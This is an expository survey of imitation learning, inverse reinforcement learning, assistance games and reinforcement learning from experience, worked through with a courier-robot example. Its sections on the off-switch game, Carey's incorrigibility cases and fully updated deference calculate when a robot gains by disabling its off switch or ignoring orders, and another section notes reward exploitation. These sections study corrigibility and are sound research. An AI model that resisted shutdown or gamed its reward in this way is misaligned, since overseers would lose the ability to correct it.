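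Economists rely on the same argument when they predict the effects of untried laws. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past behaviour alone couldn't show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what car buyers want and simulated the market under other tax rates. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

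### Rewards that make the expert optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator is an expert who acts optimally, and looked for the reward functions that would make the recorded behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives their condition for a world with a finite number of states. Label the actions so that the expert's choice in every state is $a_1$. Then for every other action $a$,

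$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_a$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from any state to any other under action $a$. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ lists the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state if the expert keeps acting as usual. So the condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The current state's reward doesn't affect this comparison because it is the same for every action.

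Let $c$ be the penalty for stepping on the flowers, which lowers the flower bed's return to $8 - c$. If the courier had taken the pavement every time, any $c$ of 2 or more would fit. A reward of zero everywhere would also fit, since it makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell chose among the rewards that fit by favouring those under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin. They also favoured small rewards, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on smallness. If the flower penalty $c$ is the only unknown, this means maximising $(c - 2) - \lambda c$, up to some ceiling on $c$. The result is the ceiling when $\lambda$ is below 1 and a penalty of 2 when $\lambda$ is above 1, so the penalty comes from the engineers' settings and not from the courier.

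The real record is even harder for this method, because the courier used both routes. Someone who always acts optimally and still takes both routes must find them equally good, so $c$ has to be exactly 2, whether the record contains five crossings or fifty.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to guarantee good behaviour without finding the true reward. They describe each state by $k$ features, numbers between 0 and 1 that record things like whether the car is in the right-hand lane. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. A policy's expected return is then

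$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \quad \text{where} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The list $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature counts, the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same expected return under every set of weights. If the distance between their feature counts is at most $\epsilon$, their expected returns differ by at most $\epsilon$, provided that the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1. A learner that closely matches the expert's feature counts therefore does about as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if it never finds out what that reward is.

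The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is below $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use RL to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the engineers can inspect the policies and pick one, or mix them so that the average feature counts come close to the expert's. With the mixture, the courier would take the pavement 95% of the time and the flower bed 5%, the same as with behavioural cloning.

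The advantage over cloning appears in larger problems, because the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee success depends on the number of features, not the number of states. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a 128 by 128 grid with 16,384 states but only 64 features. Their method came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while a learner that copied the expert's action in each square needed far more.

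They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned all five. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for a "nice" driver who avoided other cars and +0.234 for a "nasty" driver who tried to hit them. These weights make sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they are right. It only covers behaviour in the environment where the driving was demonstrated. To work in a new environment, the system needs a reward that is correct, or at least close.

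### People as noisy choosers

Many different policies can produce the same feature counts. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008 to choose the most random one, the one with the greatest entropy, because it assumes nothing beyond the counts. When actions have predictable results, this leads to a simple formula for the probability of a whole route $\tau$:

$$P_w(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta\, w \cdot f(\tau)}$$

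Here $f(\tau)$ contains the feature counts of the route, $w \cdot f(\tau)$ is its return, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with its value. The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the better options. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they get closer to always choosing the best one. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles actions with uncertain results. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

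The learner looks for the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. With $\beta = 1$, the direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla_w \log P = \bar f_{\text{expert}} - \mathbb{E}_{P_w}[f]$$

The update is the expert's average feature counts minus those that the model expects under its current weights. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* that it raises the reward of features that appear in the demonstration and lowers the reward of features that the current policy produces. It stops when the two sets of counts agree.

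The courier crossed the flowers in 5% of deliveries. With no flower penalty, the model predicts a crossing in 88% of them, because the flower bed's return is higher by 2 and $e^2/(1+e^2) \approx 0.88$. The gap is large, so the penalty rises. At $c = 2$ the model predicts 50%, which is still too many. The final value follows from the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} = e^{\,6 - (8 - c)} = e^{\,c - 2}, \quad \text{so} \quad c = 2 + \ln 19 \approx 4.94$$

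Stepping on the flowers is therefore about as bad as walking 4.94 extra steps. With that penalty, the return from crossing the flower bed is 3.06. If roadworks lengthen the pavement to six steps, four more than the short cut, the pavement's return is 4, and a robot that maximises the inferred reward still takes the pavement. If the pavement grows to eight steps, six more than the short cut, its return is 2, and the robot crosses the flowers. A robot that only copied the recorded behaviour could not work out which route to take in either case.

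The model also predicts that the courier would keep off the flowers in about 72% of deliveries with the six-step pavement and about 26% with the eight-step pavement. Engineers could check these predictions by watching the courier during the roadworks.

The formula can also describe people who never make mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, people always choose the best option, but the observer can't see everything that affects the choice. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form. The courier's five crossings could be lapses, or it could have been raining on those days. The difference hardly matters for predicting the courier, but a robot probably shouldn't copy the lapses and perhaps should copy the response to rain.

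### Learning from comparisons

The same formula is behind most reward models for language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, the probability that a judge prefers output $A$ to output $B$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training adjusts $r$ to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible. If a judge who watches both deliveries prefers the pavement in 95 out of 100 comparisons, the difference in reward is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. This equals $c - 2$ in the courier calculation, because the difference in value there is also the logarithm of the odds.

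Comparisons have an advantage over records of behaviour because engineers know which options the judge had, whereas with a record they have to guess. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) note in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that researchers studying travellers' routes don't see which other routes the travellers considered. Someone who walks past a short cut may dislike it or not know it exists. Comparisons also work for tasks the judge can't do. For example, people can easily tell whether a simulated robot is running properly, though almost nobody could work out the control signals to make it run (The Gradient).

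### What the methods assume about their data

Besides the record itself, IRL depends on three things:

- A model of how people choose. The courier calculation assumed an inverse temperature of 1, and with 2 the same record would give a penalty of only 3.47, at which the robot would refuse the six-step pavement.
- Knowledge of the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action leads to. A choice shows a preference only relative to what the other actions would have brought about. Rawat and Rust add that researchers usually assume the person's beliefs about this are correct.
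- Features that include what matters. If the robot's features cover distance and surface but not flowers, it may conclude that the courier likes paving stones, and then walk across a flower bed that has stepping stones in it.

Before facing any of these problems, a machine would in practice have to turn raw observations, such as video, into a record of what the person did and could have done. *IRL in General Environments* observes that researchers often leave open how it would do this.

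Abbeel and Ng show that the loss from missing features is at most proportional to the part of the reward that the listed features can't express. But people forget to list things that nobody has disturbed yet. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that RL agents are indifferent to anything their designers leave out. They suggest looking for the missing preferences in the environment, since people have already arranged it to suit themselves. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that somebody took care not to break it.

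Lindner and colleagues extended this idea to simulated robots by running the simulation backwards from a single observed state to work out what must have happened. When shown a robot balancing on its front leg, their program could sometimes infer how the robot got there and reproduce the skill. They acknowledge that this method can't replace other evidence, since someone's room may be messy only because they are too busy to clean it.

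According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. This shows that IRL works on a very large scale, but not that the inferred rewards carry over to new situations, which is the main reason for wanting them. Tran and colleagues reviewed the evidence from transport and found that it was still limited on transfer between networks and on the effects of real interventions.

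### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the person acts as if nobody were watching, and the robot learns passively. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) identifies two problems with this. First, a robot that learns the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning should want that person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. Second, expert behaviour is often a poor way to teach. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if a pot stays on the hotplate too long.

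They proposed a two-player game, now often called an assistance game. The person knows the reward function, and the robot begins with only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Both players act, each sees what the other does, and both receive the same reward, which is the person's. The robot's fixed goal is to maximise that reward, whatever it turns out to be. The robot doesn't have to be programmed to learn, nor the person told to teach, because both gain from it.

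In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person shows a robot which parts of a grid are valuable. An expert who maximises reward walks to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A person who knows that the robot is learning gives up some reward to visit a second valuable area as well, so that the robot learns about both. Similarly, a courier who was teaching the robot might deliberately walk a six-step detour. They prove that expert demonstration is not, in general, the person's best strategy, even when the robot runs an IRL algorithm that assumes the person is demonstrating expertly. So a user who tries to help the robot learn may violate the assumption its inference depends on.

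### The off-switch game

Assistance games also address a problem of control. A robot that maximises a fixed reward usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't earn the reward while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about the reward can instead give the robot a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose the courier robot finds a short cut across a lawn. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the owner not minding, which would make the short cut worth +4 to the owner, and 0.2 to the owner minding a lot, which would make it worth −6. The robot can cross at once (disabling its off switch if necessary), switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the owner can let it go ahead or switch it off. The owner knows the true value and, we assume for now, always chooses correctly.

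| Robot's choice | Owner doesn't mind (0.8) | Owner minds (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 4 | −6 | 2.0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

Waiting is best. It beats crossing by 1.2, the harm the owner prevents (0.2 × 6). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

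This works because the owner's decision contains information about the reward. If lightning, rather than the owner, switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only 1.0, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

People also make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $3.2 - 4.4e$. With an error rate of 10% this is 2.76, so the robot still waits. Above about 27%, it crosses without asking. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the owner doesn't mind, crossing is worth 3.90 and waiting is worth $3.96 - 4.02e$, so an error rate of 1.5% is enough to make the robot ignore the switch. A robot that is completely certain waits only if the owner never makes mistakes.

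Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is how quickly the probability that the person allows the action rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the quality of the person's judgement. The second is the value lost when the person overrules the robot at random.

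A robot should sometimes ignore its off switch. In one example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. Designers can make a robot obedient by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, but the robot is then less useful because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

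It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models trained on comparisons. The standard training method doesn't represent uncertainty about the reward model's scores, so it doesn't give the language model the reason to accept correction that the off-switch game describes.

### When deference disappears

The theorem requires the robot to have the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes the robot ignore instructions. A robot can choose a safe route worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky route is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1,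 so it takes that route whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky route is worth −50. These cases contribute an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can expect to gain from all the others. A shutdown button does not help, because the faulty robot's calculation gives it no reason to obey the button either.

Carey then considers several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can guarantee an expected reward of 0.9, unless the robot can take a path that avoids the place where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down every time, so it is useless. Giving the robot a reward exactly equal to what it would lose by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button leaves it slightly better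 off.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the faulty robot was too confident. In Carey's game, the robot assumes that people give a random order less than 1% of the time. If it also assigned just a 1% probability to the correct sign, the correct sign would explain an order to take the safe route much better than a slip would, and the robot would obey. Carey answers that designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable, and then implement that uncertainty without serious bugs. People want an off switch for the cases in which this has gone wrong.

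Even a robot that checks its own model can fail. Under one proposal, the robot follows orders for a while, tests whether its model predicts them, and obeys permanently if the model predicts them poorly. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Its predictions look perfect, so it passes the test and then takes the bad action forever.

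Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises a different objection, which applies even if the code has no bugs. Instead of obeying, an uncertain robot can avoid shutdown, learn what people want by observing them, and then act on what it learns. In the lawn example, waiting for an owner who makes mistakes 10% of the time is worth 2.76. Disabling the switch and studying the owner until the answer is certain is worth 3.2, minus any value lost by studying. If that loss is below 0.44, the robot gains by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because the owner's decision is the only source of information in their game.

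Making a robot's uncertainty about the reward impossible to resolve doesn't keep it deferring to people. If people's behaviour is evidence about the reward, the robot can learn from it and eventually stop deferring. If their behaviour isn't evidence, the robot has no reason to defer, and it maximises the average reward over the possibilities. Uncertainty may not keep a robot obedient even while it is still learning, because a robot that can predict where its learning will end may already act on that prediction.

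The best reply is that a robot that learns the owner's true wishes and then ignores a mistaken order is doing what the owner wants. In the lawn example, the owner is better off with 3.2 than with 2.76. Arbital accepts that if designers could specify a starting point from which learning reliably led to people's true values, most of the problem of building a safe superintelligence would be solved. The objection is that nobody knows how to do this, so a robot may end up confident in a wrong conclusion, and by then it has no reason to listen. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but uncertain which colour that is.

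Both objections therefore depend on whether the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses. The imitator that asks for help has a similar weakness, because its guarantees hold only if the demonstrator's true policy is among those it considers. *Human Control* (2023) adds conditions for an assistance-game agent to shut down when it should, including that the person never asks for shutdown unnecessarily and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

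Some researchers conclude that shutdown should not depend on the inferred reward. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, and Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its rewards or cause a catastrophe. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety rewards. Designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly, but those rewards cover far less than everything a person wants.

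## The case for learning by trial and error

Imitation learning and IRL both need a person who has already done the task. If no courier has crossed a new housing estate, the robot has nobody to copy and no choices to infer a preference from. It could still find a route by trial and error.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI now has more to gain from trial and error than from further human data. They accept that copying people gave language models a very wide range of skills. But they think that human data good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and that it can't contain a theorem nobody has thought of. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure soon stops helping, because the model outgrows it. An agent's own experience stays useful because the agent reaches new situations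 as it improves.

Silver and Sutton also argue that only consequences can correct the mistakes that people share. A machine that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by making predictions and running experiments. They object to human ratings for a similar reason. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it can only reward recipes that already look good. If somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tasted, the agent can discover that an odd recipe works. Silver and Sutton call this second kind of signal a grounded reward, and it can come from a person as long as the person is reporting an effect.

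Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model's training text shows what a person wrote in some situation, but nothing during the model's normal use shows whether its own reply was right. In RL, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against what happens. Patel suggested that imitation could still provide a starting point, because a model that gets some answers right can then learn from rewards. Sutton replied that this has never worked well in practice, because researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who rely on experience and computing power.

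Patel's suggestion describes how companies now train language models, and he cited the models' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because a system can work out consequences by computation, but it has to learn how the physical world behaves. The distinction is fair, but by drawing it Sutton concedes that an imitator can go on to learn by trial and error wherever a program can check the results.

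They also disagreed about how much animals and people learn by imitation. Sutton said that there is "no basic animal learning process called imitation". He argued that infants wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of which movements to make, and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel gave the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. It involves so many steps, from making bait to preparing meat that won't poison anyone, that no individual could reason them out, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

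Even if Sutton is right about squirrels, the comparison may not tell us much about language models. A child who hears a word doesn't observe the muscle commands that produced it and has to find them by trying. A language model doesn't have to do this because, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, pretraining turns an observation directly into behaviour. After seeing that the next letter is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context.

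### The policy gradient

The RL update rule, which makes an action more likely if it scores above average, follows the policy gradient. This is the direction of change in the policy's adjustable numbers $\theta$ that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_{<t})\,(G - b)\right]$$

The average is over runs that the policy produces, $G$ is the return of the run, and $b$ is a baseline, usually the average return. The formula follows because the gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability of a run is a product of policy terms and environment terms, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. The robot therefore only has to act and see what return it gets. It doesn't need to know in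 advance what each action leads to, whereas an IRL learner usually does.

For the courier robot, let $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ be the probability of taking the pavement. A small increase in $\theta$ raises $\log p$ at the rate $1-p$ and lowers $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $p$. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the baseline is 7. A trip along the pavement contributes $0.5 \times (6 - 7) = -0.5$, and a trip across the flowers contributes $-0.5 \times (8-7) = -0.5$. Both trips push $\theta$ down, so the robot becomes more likely to cross the flower bed. Without a baseline, the trips would contribute $+3$ and $-4$. The average would still be $-0.5$, but estimating it reliably would take many more trips.

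In general, the average gradient is $-2p(1-p)$, which is small when the robot rarely tries one of the routes. With a step size of 0.1, a robot that starts from the cloned policy, where $p = 0.95$, needs about 120 average updates before it takes the two routes equally often. One that starts at $p = 0.999$ needs about 5,000. If the human courier had never left the pavement and the clone copied this exactly, the robot would never try the flower bed, so it would not learn that this route scores higher.

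The formula also gives every action in a run the same credit, which makes learning slow when a run contains hundreds of actions. Many RL systems therefore learn a value function, which predicts the return from the current situation. As Sutton explained to Patel, when a chess program captures a piece, its predicted chance of winning goes up, and this increase can reinforce the capture long before the game ends.

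### What trial and error takes for granted

The written reward has to be right in every situation the learner can reach. A robot that copied the human courier would mostly keep off the flowers, even though the reward has no penalty for crossing them. A robot that learns by trial and error finds any omission that increases its reward, and a more capable one can reach more of them. Even a perfect reward would not guarantee the right goal, because the system might learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training.

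Trial and error also requires that mistakes do little harm. A Go program can lose millions of games and use up only computing time, but a robot learning about traffic could be destroyed by a single mistake. Experience in the physical world is also slow to gather. Silver and Sutton mention that a new drug still needs real trials, however good its designer is, and they think such delays may limit how fast AI could improve itself.

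Finally, the learner has to produce good behaviour often enough for rewards to reinforce it. Suppose a language model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training gives it eight attempts at a time. More than 99% of the time, all eight fail. Each attempt's reward then equals the average, so the update is zero. Training the model by imitation first helps because it makes success more common.

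### Human games and self-play

Go meets all three conditions. The rules define winning exactly, losing does no harm, and when a program plays against itself, one side wins every game. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind used Go to directly compare learning from human data with learning from self-play. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves. At each turn, it searched through possible continuations using a neural network, and the search usually found a better move than the network alone. The network then learned to choose the search's moves and to predict the winner.

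DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games by strong human players. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting the moves of human professionals. But the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The comparison shows that predicting experts well and playing well are different skills. In a sense, AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by imitation, but it imitated a version of itself that used search to stay stronger than the network alone.

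Silver and Sutton report that AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess as well as Go, discovered new strategies that professional players then adopted. Their example from mathematics, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then produced about 100 million more by working with a proof-checking program, and in 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

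### Does reward training give language models new abilities?

A language model starts RL knowing far more than a Go program that moves at random, so it is harder to tell what the rewards have added. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If it solves a problem with probability $P$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

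$$1 - (1-P)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, and the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across all their benchmarks. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for the hardest school-level problems it solved and found at least one sound solution to 24 out of 25, so lucky guesses didn't explain the result. The base model also gave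 high probabilities to the solutions that the trained model wrote.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but didn't add new ones. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend the range of problems they could solve. So in these experiments, imitating a better teacher added more new ability than trial and error did, the reverse of what happened in Go. Yue and colleagues thought that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change this. Mingjie Liu and colleagues soon reported a different result in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer, on a wider range of tasks, and it solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt.

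Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how sharpening old skills could produce a new one. Suppose a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate per step to 70%, that probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The team tested this with invented algebraic systems that no model could have seen. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the steps. Some skills got worse, including some single operations, because training maximises the average reward, which can rise even when the model gets worse at a few problems.

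Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails 128 times out of 128. The base model solves their five-step problem 0.24% of the time, so it has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The same change in the model could therefore count as a new ability if the test allows 128 attempts, and as sharpening if it allows 1,024. Yue and colleagues concede that, with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would contain a correct solution. A Go player that moves at random would also eventually play a brilliant game, but nobody would say that training it by self-play only sharpened a talent it already had.

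More recent studies suggest that the outcome depends on how engineers run the training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Training on problems the model already solved fairly often could lower pass@256, while training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised it above the base model's. The result is encouraging, although a model with a success rate of about 1% could also fail 256 times in a row. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a method that protects solutions the base model could already reach but doesn't find new ones.

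According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), RLVR improves results by changing the final choice of words and leaves the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors unchanged. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a model with 4 billion parameters before and after training. The trained version used the word "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3, and opened its answers in far fewer ways. When the researchers let the trained model override a small share of the base model's word choices, the combination solved more problems in 256 attempts than the trained model alone. Making the base model favour its most probable answers didn't reliably give the same improvement. RL therefore seems to have taught this model to make a few decisions differently, such as stopping to check whether it had counted some solutions twice.

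This evidence only partly supports Silver and Sutton. RLVR can train a model to routinely find solutions that it could hardly ever find before, and several rounds of this could improve the model a great deal. But on the benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used, a program checks answers that people already know. None of these studies tests the more ambitious claim that a language model can keep learning from the world as AlphaGo Zero learned from playing Go.

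### Why rewards help even when the data are the same

Reward training also helps when the reward model is learned from people's comparisons, as in RLHF. In theory, DPO, which trains the language model directly on those comparisons, should do just as well. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the language model's own attempts don't add any.

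Swamy and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the two routes lead to the same policy under ideal conditions. The most important condition is that the reward models and the policies come from matching classes. Any policy defines a reward model, which scores a text by adding up the log probabilities the policy gives to the text's tokens. If the engineers consider only reward models of this kind, fitting one to the comparisons and then optimising it produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly.

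The researchers then tested both routes on summarising text, using the same starting model, comparisons and training formula. One model learned from the original pairs of summaries, and the other learned from summaries it wrote itself, which a reward model ranked. GPT-4o judged the results against summaries written by people. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model trained on the original pairs won 49.7% of the time, and the model trained on its own summaries won 56.1%. A second pass through the original pairs raised the first figure only to 52.2%.

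Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Learning a simple judge takes less data than learning a good writer, and RL then searches only the policies that are best according to some simple judge. This resembles the main argument for IRL, that a reward function is simpler than the behaviour it explains. The explanation also implies that part of the benefit of reward training comes from the judge and has little to do with experience of the world. A proof checker, by contrast, can give the learner facts that weren't in any training data.

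*RL in Name Only?* questions whether the usual training of language models needs RL methods. In this training, the state is just the text so far, and the standard method spreads one final reward evenly over every token. The paper argues that this makes the training equivalent to supervised learning that takes account of outcomes. In its experiments on arithmetic and number puzzles, repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own correct and incorrect attempts worked about as well as a popular RL algorithm. The model still had to make those attempts and a program had to check them, so the result is stronger evidence against needing the complicated algorithm than against needing trial and error.

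### Can an imitator learn to keep learning?

Sutton thinks agents have to learn throughout their lives because the world is too big for anyone to teach them everything in advance. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. But people learn throughout their lives too, so a machine that copied people well enough might pick up their way of learning.

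Byrnes argues against this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). An RL program might learn to play an Atari game over a million updates, while a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, is trained to predict every move the program makes throughout that process. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and let it play. It may copy the program's play at any skill level in its training data. To copy the program's learning, however, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the program achieves by repeatedly changing its own.

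An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and find the right one, but a real imitator can only choose among the things that a fixed transformer can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run those steps, in which case the machine is learning by that algorithm rather than by imitation.

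A common objection is that a language model can write notes to itself. Byrnes replies with another thought experiment, in which engineers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed and then give it textbooks on the subject to read while it works. Nobody has run the experiment, but Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't build on what it read. For every word it produces, the model rereads the textbooks and its own notes from scratch in a limited number of processing steps, and the later ideas make no sense to a reader who hasn't absorbed the earlier ones. One commenter answered that the model could write explanations suited to how it reads, and that RL could train it to write better ones.

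Cole Wyeth, another researcher, agreed that fixed weights probably won't be enough but argued that an imitator could keep changing its weights while it works. Imitation training could teach it to change them in ways that reproduce how a person learns. Byrnes accepted this in principle, provided that engineers first had a family of learning algorithms that included something like human learning. Imitation training would then only have to select the right algorithm from that family.

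Wyeth also said that a future imitator could continue AlphaZero's improvement beyond the record, though it would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero. This brings the two positions closer together, since a record might teach a machine how to learn, but new knowledge would still have to come from new experience. His claim also weakens the safety argument for imitation. As Wyeth acknowledged, no human has lived for 1,000 years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation of 1,000 years of learning would be.

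### Rewards that users adjust

An agent that keeps learning by trial and error needs a reward that stays right as its situation changes. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust it. A neural network would compute the reward from measurable signals chosen to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The agent would learn to maximise this reward, while feedback about the user's satisfaction would gradually change the network.

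For the courier robot, this could work well. The owner sees the trampled flowers and complains, the network adds a penalty, and the robot goes back to the pavement. Silver and Sutton expect that such a system could correct many bad rewards in time. In their example, if an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also say perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

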